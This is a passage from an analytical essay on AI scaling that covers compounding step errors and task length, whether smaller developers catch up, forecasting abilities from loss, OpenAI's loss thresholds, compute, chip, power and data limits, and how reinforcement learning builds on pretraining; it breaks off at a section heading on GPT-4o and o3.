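Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like little progress on a single-step benchmark, but it lets a model complete tasks with ten times as many steps. Yann LeCun used much the same arithmetic in 2023 to argue that language models were doomed, since any fixed error rate ruins a long enough answer. Sinha and colleagues are more hopeful because they consider what happens when the error rate falls.

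The formula starts from step accuracy, though, which no scaling law gives. Tenfold compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. If the error rate per step is proportional to that loss, tenfold compute would let a model complete tasks about 1.5 times as long, and the next tenfold increase would do the same again. Returns in task length would not diminish, but each doubling would take about 49 times the compute.

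On the same assumption, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would let models complete tasks 1.6 times as long if the irreducible loss is 0.5, and 1.9 times as long if it is 0.6, both far below three million. Since GPT-4, the length of tasks that models can complete has grown by far more than a factor of 1.9, so either step errors have fallen much faster than the reducible loss or most of the growth came from something other than pretraining.

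### What happens when the assumptions fail

Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration and expect both of its assumptions to fail in practice. These failures don't all bias its results in the same direction.

Errors tend to cluster because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 98.1% on the other half. Its average is 99%, for which the formula gives 69 steps at 50% success, but across all its tasks the model would complete those of about 115 steps half the time. Average step accuracy is therefore not enough to tell how long a task a model can handle.

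Self-correction helps too. A model that makes errors in 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten of those errors does about as well as one that makes errors in 0.1% of steps. Repairing that many errors is realistic in programming, where tests expose many mistakes before they do harm. It is less realistic when the step is sending an email or a payment.

But accuracy may fall as a task goes on. To measure this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

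Sinha and colleagues gave this task to models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for clearly more turns, and the gains from size did not seem to shrink, although the researchers sensibly didn't fit a scaling law to at most four sizes per family. Taking a majority vote among several answers from a small model didn't reproduce the benefit of a larger one.

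Part of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation. To find the cause of the rest, the team edited the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes they inserted, the worse the model did, an effect they call self-conditioning. This makes some sense, because the model has learned to continue text in the way it has been going. Scale fixed the problem of length, since models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was free of errors, but even these models got worse when it contained mistakes.

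Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, both very large, could not manage more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, handled more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the formula, this fivefold difference corresponds to step accuracies of about 99.95% for Claude and 99.99% for GPT-5.

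The experiments support the claim that small improvements per step can let models complete much longer tasks, but they give less support to the claim that those improvements come from a lower pretraining loss. Larger models did better, but the largest gain came from adding reasoning. Adding up numbers is also far simpler than real work, in which there may be several good plans and the number of steps depends on the plan. Sinha and colleagues accept that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks. They did find self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which models shop on a simulated website.

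### Whether modest models catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) expect the same diminishing returns to make the biggest spenders' advantage fade over "meek" models, which come from developers with small, fixed budgets.

In their calculation, a modest developer and a leading one both begin with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. Every year, hardware provides 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Both developers benefit from this, but the leader also increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year for the modest developer and 14-fold for the leader. Gundlach and colleagues turn this into loss with a formula of the Chinchilla type, where C is effective compute:

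loss = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155.

The leader's advantage grows at first, peaking at about 0.20 after a little over three years. The gap then narrows because the leader has little loss left to remove, while the modest developer still has plenty. After ten years the gap is only 0.09, although the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much. With the smaller exponent from the 2020 scaling laws, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

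Under the same equations, the two developers' losses can also converge while the lengths of the tasks their models can complete diverge. After ten years, the modest developer has a reducible loss of about 0.10 and the leader has 0.014, which is a small difference but a ratio of about seven. If step errors are proportional to reducible loss, the leader's model would complete tasks seven times as long, compared with twice as long when the gap in loss was at its peak. The ratio would keep growing by about a fifth every year.

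Gundlach and colleagues do consider tasks with several steps. They fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a score on the exam-style benchmark MMLU, then raise that score to the power of the number of steps. Requiring up to five correct answers in a row prolongs the leader's advantage, but the advantage still disappears eventually because their curve levels off at 80%, the highest score in their data. At 80% per step, a model has an even chance of completing only about three steps, however much its developer spends. They acknowledge that the effect would be weaker on tasks where models reach high accuracy.

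The disagreement is therefore about whether step errors keep falling towards zero as the loss approaches its floor. They seem to for simple, well-defined steps, since GPT-5's result on the addition task implies an error rate of about one in 10,000. A ceiling on accuracy is much more plausible for steps that need information the model doesn't have, or a judgement on which experts disagree, and compounding then gives the leader no lasting advantage.

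The data Gundlach and colleagues collected don't settle the matter. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come close to the best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same exam. But no score can exceed 100%, so some convergence near the top is inevitable. When the researchers used parameter count as a stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow, though they call those data inconclusive.

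They also try to interpret the gap in loss by asking how much human-written text an ideal observer, who sees both models' probabilities, would need to identify the better model with 95% confidence. The observer needs about 2.65 divided by the gap in tokens, which is about 13 tokens at a gap of 0.20 and about 30 at 0.09. So even after ten years of convergence, a couple of sentences would be enough to identify the better model.

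Gundlach and colleagues explain the convergence by arguing that only so many abilities help to predict human text, so bigger models master ever narrower and rarer ones. They list exceptions. A small set of tokens can depend on an important skill, as the answers to sums depend on arithmetic. In competition, a slight edge can decide who wins. RL and synthetic data (training text generated by models) can teach an AI model things that are not in human text, and the researchers are unsure whether their own model applies there. Leading developers now rely heavily on RL, so this last exception covers a large part of current practice.

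### Predicting particular abilities

A developer who can predict the next model's loss also wants to know what that model will be able to do. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Forecasts of overall strength have worked much better than forecasts of particular abilities.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that the way multiple-choice tests work is one reason scores are hard to predict. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the most tempting wrong option 0.01, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 0.06 and the wrong one 0.08. It gives the correct option three times the probability that the small model did, but it gets the question wrong.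 To forecast the score, one would have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options as well.

The tests covered five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the measure compared the correct answer with the other options. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the relation further.

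In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study to see how performance changed as the loss fell. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it was noisy, showed no trend, got worse, rose and fell, or jumped suddenly. Scale still helped on some of the other 61%, since a sudden jump is also an improvement. Some of the irregularity comes from the experiments themselves. One reading-comprehension test showed no trend in one group of models because their losses were too close together, but the trend was clearer in a group with a wider range of losses.

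Lourie and colleagues also found that how two sets of training data compare can depend on the text used to measure loss. When they measured loss on web text, models trained on two different collections of text did equally well on a common-sense test at a given loss. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on one collection did much better on the test despite a worse loss. On a different test, switching between web text and code reversed which collection looked better. OpenAI reports its loss only on code, so if it changed its training data between 2023 and 2026, the same loss in those two years could go with different abilities outside programming.

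More recent work suggests that changes in training data are the main complication. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds to capability as long as the training data stay the same, even if the developer changes the model's size, architecture or tokenizer. However, leading developers change their data frequently.

Other researchers have obtained better forecasts by relying less on the average loss:

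- *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) skips the loss and fits benchmark accuracy directly to training compute, with predictable results.
- *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a small neural network on the losses of individual tokens, because averaging hides useful information. Its predictions for 66 tasks were off by about 2 percentage points on average, against more than 3 for a standard S-shaped curve.
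- *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses a separate measure for each task and extrapolates from early in a training run to a point with about 18 times the compute.

These methods are useful when there is already a benchmark on which some models do better than chance, but they help little with an ability that no model has yet shown. Post-training adds further uncertainty because it can shift scores substantially at the same pretraining compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out.

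### OpenAI's thresholds

Jakub Pachocki's post for OpenAI links abilities to levels of loss. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step written reasoning, which encouraged OpenAI to develop reasoning models. Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year before groundbreaking results began with a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them.

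In this view, pretraining creates latent abilities, and prompting and RL then draw them out. That would explain why GPT-4.5 had a lower capability score than o3 despite its lower loss. GPT-4.5 had the better base model, but o3 had far more training to draw out its latent abilities. A low loss could be necessary for some abilities but not sufficient.

Pachocki matched these abilities to levels of loss after the fact, and grants that nobody could have known beforehand at what loss each would appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said more bluntly that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. thezvi doubts that the lower loss necessarily caused the jump in mathematics, since everything in AI keeps improving over time. Reinforcement learning, reasoning and tools improved over the same four years, and with only 13 models from one company,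 almost anything that increased steadily would correlate with the new abilities.

In 2026, OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times faster, but overall capability scores such as the ECI did not break from their trend in the same way, which makes a tight link between loss and ability harder to defend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation from METR that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts a single next token, but a model taking a benchmark can often write thousands of tokens before it answers. A model that improves at prediction may not improve equally at using those tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that has had less review than its usual reports.

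Compounding errors are another reason to be wary of thresholds. A model that gets 95% of steps right completes a 100-step task less than 1% of the time. At 98% it succeeds 13% of the time, at 99% 37% and at 99.9% 90%. Someone who tries the task with each new model would seem to see the ability appear suddenly, although step accuracy improved gradually. The ability to do a 1,000-step task would seem to appear later. On this account, a loss of 0.76 is not special, and the apparent thresholds depend on which tasks people happened to try.

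OpenAI could test the causal claim by taking base models with losses of, say, 0.90, 0.82 and 0.76, giving them the same RL training and the same inference compute, and testing them on the same open problems. If only the 0.76 model solved any, that would be good evidence for a threshold in pretraining. If the others also solved some, but fewer, loss would affect the success rate without there being a threshold.

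The significance of a loss of 0.69 also depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which is unknown. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly near this floor, while smaller reductions bring larger leaps in intelligence. The next table shows what a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would involve for three possible floors. The figures are only rough, because they use the scaling exponent from the refitted Chinchilla law and again assume that step errors are proportional to reducible loss.

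| Assumed irreducible loss | Share of reducible loss removed | Increase in task length | Effective compute needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 27% | 1.4 times | 6 times |
| 0.60 | 44% | 1.8 times | 25 times |
| 0.65 | 64% | 2.8 times | 290 times |

With a higher floor, the same fall in loss produces a larger leap, as Pachocki expects, but the compute needed rises much faster than the size of the leap. The calculation also assumes that the last of the reducible loss matters as much for real tasks as the rest did. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that bigger models gain increasingly rare and narrow abilities, the leap could be much smaller than the table suggests. And if the floor is above 0.70, no amount of scaling will bring OpenAI's models into the range where Pachocki expects the next abilities to appear.

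## Computing power that has not yet gone into a finished model

Reaching a loss of 0.69 would probably take OpenAI several times more effective compute, and perhaps far more. Better methods can supply part of that, but the rest has to come from chips. Leading developers have far more chips than any one model has used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the data-centre power that OpenAI has disclosed into an equivalent number of H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023. The last column below shows how much computation all those chips could perform in 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, a typical rate for large training runs.

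| End of year | OpenAI's data-centre power | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | 5 × 10²⁷ |

Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If GPT-4.5 took ten times that, as Karpathy estimated, OpenAI could have trained it in about two weeks using all the computing power it had in late 2024. A year later OpenAI had four times as much computing power, but GPT-5, its 2025 flagship, had taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

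### Where the rest of the compute goes

Hardly any of these chips are idle. The best evidence of how they are used comes from the accounts Anthropic filed for its share offering. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of this went to serving paying customers, and at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

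Final training runs are probably a small part of that $5.93 billion. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a rental price of around $2 an hour for an H100 in spring 2026. At that price, the run would cost $140 million, or 2.4% of the research bill for those six months. Most of the rest presumably went to experiments, since developers test each change on small models before using it in a large run, and to failed runs, RL and unreleased models.

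Anthropic could move more chips to a final training run, but only by taking them from other uses. It manages its compute as one shared pool, and it says customers want more than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, it earned nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. Serving the customers it turned away might have earned less per dollar, but Anthropic would still give up a lot of revenue by moving chips from serving to training. A developer could therefore put "unused" compute into a bigger model, but it would lose revenue or other work by doing so.

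### Delays and bursts

Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it expects to use it. Installation takes a few weeks to three months, judging by the cloud company CoreWeave. A large pretraining run then takes another three or four months, followed by reinforcement learning and testing. Money a developer commits today may not lead to the release of a better model for a year and a half or two years.

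Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in early 2025, used delays like these to explain why AI progress since GPT-4 had felt slow. Training compute had barely grown. Every leading model then available except xAI's Grok 3 had used an amount of compute close to GPT-4's or below it (Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably used about twice as much). The gains of those two years had come from better methods and data. The next generation would be trained on about 100,000 H100s and use around 3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than ten times GPT-4's total. He therefore expected a jump at least as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

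To estimate the size of the jump, Erdil assumed that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every five months, which is at the fast end of Epoch AI's estimates. A tenfold increase in compute is 3.3 doublings, equivalent to about 17 months of such progress. Ordinary progress would add another ten months by the end of 2025. The total of 27 months was more progress than the field had made since GPT-4 came out.

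If scaling worked, why had nobody done it sooner? Some people took the flat spending as a sign that developers had stopped believing in it. Erdil thought this weak evidence, because spending had also paused after GPT-3 and there were good practical reasons for it to come in bursts:

- If a run will cost half as much in five months, it often pays to wait and use the chips for experiments or for serving customers.
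- A tenfold increase needs new engineering in both hardware and software, and large runs often fail on the way.
- A run lasts months but the chips last years, so the cluster costs about ten times as much as the run. A $300 million model needs at least $3 billion of equipment.
- OpenAI and Anthropic depended on cloud companies for that equipment, and those companies might want to see results before they paid for more.

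Several of these constraints affected all the developers at about the same time, which is why progress could pause and then resume across the whole field at once.

Grok 3 was the only available test of the argument, and the result was ambiguous. It used about ten times the compute of its best rivals but was only somewhat better. Erdil attributed this to xAI's less efficient methods and compared Grok 3 with xAI's Grok 2 instead. Grok 3 used 10 to 15 times as much compute as Grok 2 and was far better. Comparing models from one company is the right way to isolate the effect of scale, but xAI was also catching up on methods over the same period, so the comparison somewhat overstates that effect, as Erdil acknowledged.

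A bigger gap is that the argument shows when developers will have ten times the compute but not how they will use it.

### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run than GPT-4.5

Each earlier GPT generation was about a hundred times larger than the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue the pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was a disaster from OpenAI's point of view.

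By then OpenAI could also improve a model with much less additional computing power by scaling up RL instead of pretraining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends 5 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and 10²⁴ on RL. Ten times as much RL adds 9 × 10²⁴ operations, while ten times as much pretraining adds 4.5 × 10²⁶, which is fifty times as many. RL is therefore the better use of computing power unless the larger base model brings a far bigger gain. This advantage shrinks as RL grows, and it disappears once the two stages use the same number of operations. The small pretraining run behind GPT-5 is therefore consistent with a belief that scaling pretraining had stopped working, but it is equally consistent with RL temporarily offering more improvement for the same computing power.

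GPT-5 also had to serve ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, and in 2025 most of the available hardware was bad at serving very large models.

### Memory and the size of a model

To produce a token, chips must read the model's parameters from memory. They must also store data about every conversation in progress, which can take as much memory as the model itself. A group of chips with very fast connections can share this work, but connections between groups are slower. The memory of one group therefore roughly limits how large a model can be before it becomes slow or expensive to run.

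The next table assumes that the parameters fill half of the memory and that each takes four bits, about the smallest format in practical use.

| Hardware | Memory of one group | Parameters it can hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server with 8 H100s | 0.64 TB | 0.64 trillion |
| GB200 rack with 72 chips | 14 TB | 14 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra rack (planned) | 110 TB | 110 trillion |

Training compute gives a rough estimate of how large a model developers would like to serve. Most large models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If this active share is one in eight, and the best split of compute is about 120 training tokens per active parameter, then the formula C ≈ 6ND gives a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations about 530 billion active parameters and 4.2 trillion in total. The assumed ratio of 120 is well above Chinchilla's 20, partly because these sparse models need more text.

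A model of that size fills seven H100 servers. Reading half the memory of an H100 takes about 10 milliseconds, so a token that passes through seven servers in turn takes at least 70 milliseconds, and the user gets at most 14 tokens a second. Guessing several tokens ahead can roughly triple the speed. The same model fits on a GB200 rack with memory left over, but these racks were scarce until well into 2026. So in 2024 and 2025 developers could train models that they couldn't serve well, and GPT-4.5's very high price is consistent with its being such a model.

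The same shortage would have held back RL, because a model that is slow to serve is also slow to generate the attempts it learns from. This may be why GPT-4.5 never came out as a reasoning model.

Memory isn't a hard limit on model size. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, served its V3 model on units of 320 chips spread over 40 ordinary servers, and others could probably do the same with clever engineering. But V3 has under a trillion parameters, and it is unclear how well the method works for a model ten times larger. At least one larger model appeared once the new racks arrived, as would be expected if memory was the main obstacle.

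### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Its price per token was about five times as high, so Todd infers that it was about five times larger. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, it represented about six months of progress in two months.

Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, a model in its usual size class, only nine days after Mythos Preview, so the two presumably shared most of the company's latest methods. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend of earlier Claude models, and Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above it. The gap of 4.8 points is therefore a rough estimate of what the extra size added, equal to about four months of progress at the trend's 13.6 points a year.

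That is a real gain, but it is hard to say how much compute it took. With the best split between parameters and training data, a model with five times the active parameters needs 25 times the compute, and the gain would be only 3.4 points per tenfold increase. But the price may exaggerate the model's size, since Anthropic later sold Mythos 5 at only twice the price of Opus 4.6. A model twice the size would need four times the compute, and the gain would be 8 points per tenfold increase, close to the 10 points that separate GPT-4.5 from GPT-4o. Mythos Preview may also have had more RL, and Opus 4.7 may have learned from the larger model's output, which would hide part of the gap.

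Todd thought the jump was most likely either a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in compute. Such an increase would bring future gains forward, and Anthropic couldn't keep repeating it. Opus 4.7's return to the old trend fits this explanation. Mythos Preview also wasn't clearly ahead of the trend for the whole field. Outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's public scale put it about where one would expect that month's best model to be. Anthropic had been somewhat behind, so a large jump for the company was not a large jump for the field.

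### Claude models below 10²⁶ operations

Outsiders had estimated that the largest Claude models of 2026 took about 10²⁷ operations to train, but Kaplan's December article put most of that year's models below 10²⁶, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The report also cites Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, who said that outsiders generally overestimate what it takes to train Claude and that some of the models below 10²⁶ advanced the frontier.

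Most Claude models of 2026 had less than five times the training compute of GPT-4, which is three years older, and less than a third of Grok 3's. The Mythos models are the most likely exceptions. Epoch AI's long-run trend of four- to fivefold growth a year would put the largest runs of 2026 at 1 to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The comparison is a little unfair, since that trend follows the largest models in the field and "most Claude models" includes small, cheap ones, but it also includes models that led the field when they came out.

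Anthropic has an interest in these figures because it likes to present itself as efficient. McCandlish says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. But he also used the figures to argue for rules that would cover more of Anthropic's own models. The company now recommends that regulation of large developers' models start at 10²⁵ operations instead of the 10²⁶ it accepted for a California law. McCandlish conceded that publishing the figures hurts the company competitively, so I see no strong reason to doubt them.

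Limited memory doesn't explain such small runs. At the same ratios as before, a run of 10²⁶ operations produces a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and a single GB200 rack has more than four times the memory needed to hold it. Anthropic more likely found better uses for its chips, or didn't want to charge Mythos prices for every model.

### What one gigawatt could do

Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI work out at about 900,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second with the 16-bit numbers common in training, and 90 days are 7.8 million seconds. At 40% of peak speed, a one-gigawatt site could therefore perform

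900,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁷ operations.

A gigawatt can power about 800,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, each performing 1.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. This gives a total of 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly the same as the previous result. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly double both totals.

This is about 28 times the 10²⁶ that most Claude models stayed under, so the site could finish a run of that size in a little over three days. Sites this large now exist. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since xAI opened one with 100,000 H100s in August 2024. If that pace has held, the record is now around 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

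The next table shows what larger runs would involve, based on 120 tokens per active parameter, one in eight parameters active, and a price of $2 per H100-hour. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the costs shown are somewhat high.

| Training compute | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Cost of the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ | 0.37 trillion | 3 trillion | 45 trillion | $0.14 billion |
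| 2.8 × 10²⁷ (one gigawatt for 90 days) | 2 trillion | 16 trillion | 240 trillion | $3.9 billion |
| 2 × 10²⁸ | 5.3 trillion | 42 trillion | 630 trillion | $28 billion |

These figures show that there is room for much larger runs, but not that such runs would be worthwhile. Going from the first row to the second removes about 45% of the remaining reducible loss, according to the refitted scaling law. The run costs 28 times as much, and the resulting model costs about five times as much to serve. The same chips might instead have been used for two dozen runs of 10²⁶ operations or thousands of experiments. A developer that finds a method twice as efficient gets the benefit in every later model, without the higher serving cost.

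A large training run is easiest to justify when cheaper improvements are running out, or when some customers will pay five times the price for a model that solves problems other models can't. The developer can also use the large model to train smaller ones without ever offering it widely. Mythos Preview suggests Anthropic thought at least one increase in scale was worthwhile.

### Money, chips and power

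The leading companies can afford a $3.9 billion run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year. If Anthropic still gave two thirds of its compute to research, the run would take more than half of one quarter's research budget. That is a large share for one model, but it would be modest after another year or two of such growth.

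It is less clear whether the growth can last. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as its test case and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five biggest compute deals would cost about $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice the company's annualised revenue in mid-2026. Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing quickly to pay for what it has ordered, almost regardless of what lenders think about scaling laws.

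Chip supply limits the total computing power available for AI more than it limits any single training run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimated that a leading training run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the computing power used in leading runs grows 4.5-fold a year and the world's stock grows 2.5-fold, a leading run would need all the world's AI chips in about six years.

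Long before that, the leading companies would run out of chips to rent from others. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's output. To sustain fourfold growth beyond that point, this spending would have to more than double every year, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

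For the next model or two, customers' competing demand for chips matters more. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and chip rental prices rose by about 30% that spring after years of decline. Higher prices make it more expensive to divert chips from paying users to training.

Electricity supply looks manageable over the same period. OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, when a one-gigawatt training run would need less than a tenth of that capacity. *AI in 2030* also expects developers to spread large jobs over several sites, which would reduce the demand on any one local grid.

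Developers can also get more compute out of the same chips by training for longer, but the benefit is limited because finishing a longer run by a given date means starting earlier, with older methods and chips. If methods and hardware together improve exponentially at a rate g, the effective compute of a run of length T is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is highest when T = 1/g. With the 3.9-fold yearly improvement that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, g is 1.37 a year and the best length is just under nine months.

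Epoch AI arrived at about the same limit and expected leading developers to reach it around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. Longer training runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so that growth would slow noticeably once runs stopped getting longer. But if the largest runs today take only three or four months, developers are still well short of the limit and could double their compute by training for twice as long.

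Companies could also agree to leave compute unused. Under Pachocki's proposal for limits based on loss, which Kaplan was answering, a company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone. Companies that kept to such limits might not start a larger run even if everyone expected it to be profitable.

### Running out of text

A one-gigawatt training run lasting 90 days would ideally use about 240 trillion tokens. Outside estimates put the usable stock, including images and video, at around 200 trillion, of which perhaps half is text. That figure is more an assumption than a measurement, since developers keep their datasets secret and also collect private data such as code from their users. But it suggests that fresh data will stop being plentiful at around the next large increase in pretraining. *AI in 2030* also projected that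 high-quality human text would become scarce before the end of the decade. Training datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year, and the stock of human writing grows much more slowly.

The easiest remedy is to use the same text more than once. Experiments on smaller models suggest that training on the same text about four times works nearly as well as training on the same amount of new text, and that further repeats help less and less. A developer can also train a larger model on less text than would be ideal.

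The run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations would ideally use 630 trillion tokens, about 3.2 times the assumed stock. If the developer repeats no text, it must make the model 3.2 times the optimal size. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, the result is no better than a well-balanced run with 63% of the compute. If it divides the shortfall evenly, with a model 1.8 times the optimal size and 1.8 passes over the data, the result matches a well-balanced run with 89% of the compute, provided that repeated text is as useful as new text. The formula comes from much smaller models of a different design, so the percentages are only indicative, but they suggest that a shortage of text would make large runs somewhat less efficient for a few years without stopping them. A model with 1.8 times the active parameters would also cost 1.8 times as much to serve.

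Synthetic data could relax the limit further. A model can attempt a mathematics problem a hundred times, a program can check the answers, and the correct solutions become new training text. This lets developers use compute to produce data, and *AI in 2030* predicts that it will allow training compute to keep growing even if the supply of human text grows much more slowly. The method works best where checking is easy and reliable, as in mathematics and programming. No program can reliably check answers in history or legal judgement, and a model trained on its own unchecked essays may mostly learn its mistakes. The shortage of text could therefore slow progress in such subjects while hardly affecting those where answers can be checked.

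## How far reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

Problems with checkable answers can be used to produce synthetic text, and also to train a model directly through reinforcement learning (RL). RL is the main reason OpenAI's models improved so much while the loss of its base models barely changed.

### One training step

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical setup. At each step the model receives 48 mathematics problems and makes 16 attempts at each, writing up to about 14,000 tokens per attempt. A program compares each final answer with the known one. If the program scores a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right, the average score is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts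 more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Reinforcement learning (RL) gives a model information very slowly. In pretraining, the model learns from every token of a text. At a loss of 0.9 nats (1.3 bits) per token, a text of 10,000 tokens supplies about 13,000 bits. An RL attempt of the same length receives a single pass-or-fail grade, which supplies at most one bit on average, and only 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time. The grade also doesn't show which of the 10,000 tokens mattered, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning gets the same credit as a sound proof. The model also has to generate each attempt before learning from it, which adds about a third to the arithmetic and much more to the time.

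RL still changes behaviour greatly because it selects among things the model can already do. Suppose a base model checks its work in one attempt out of 50, and checking makes success more likely. Raising that rate from 2% to 90% takes, in principle, only about 5.5 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 45), and the habit then helps on every problem. Most of the 13,000 bits in a text, by contrast, concern wording the model will never need, and some of those bits are noise that no model could learn.

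This fits the view in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that RL elicits abilities that pretraining created. Long RL runs may do more than that, though. Khatri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, ProRL, in which 16,000 GPU-hours of RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model led to solution strategies that the base model had not shown.

### GPT-4o and o3

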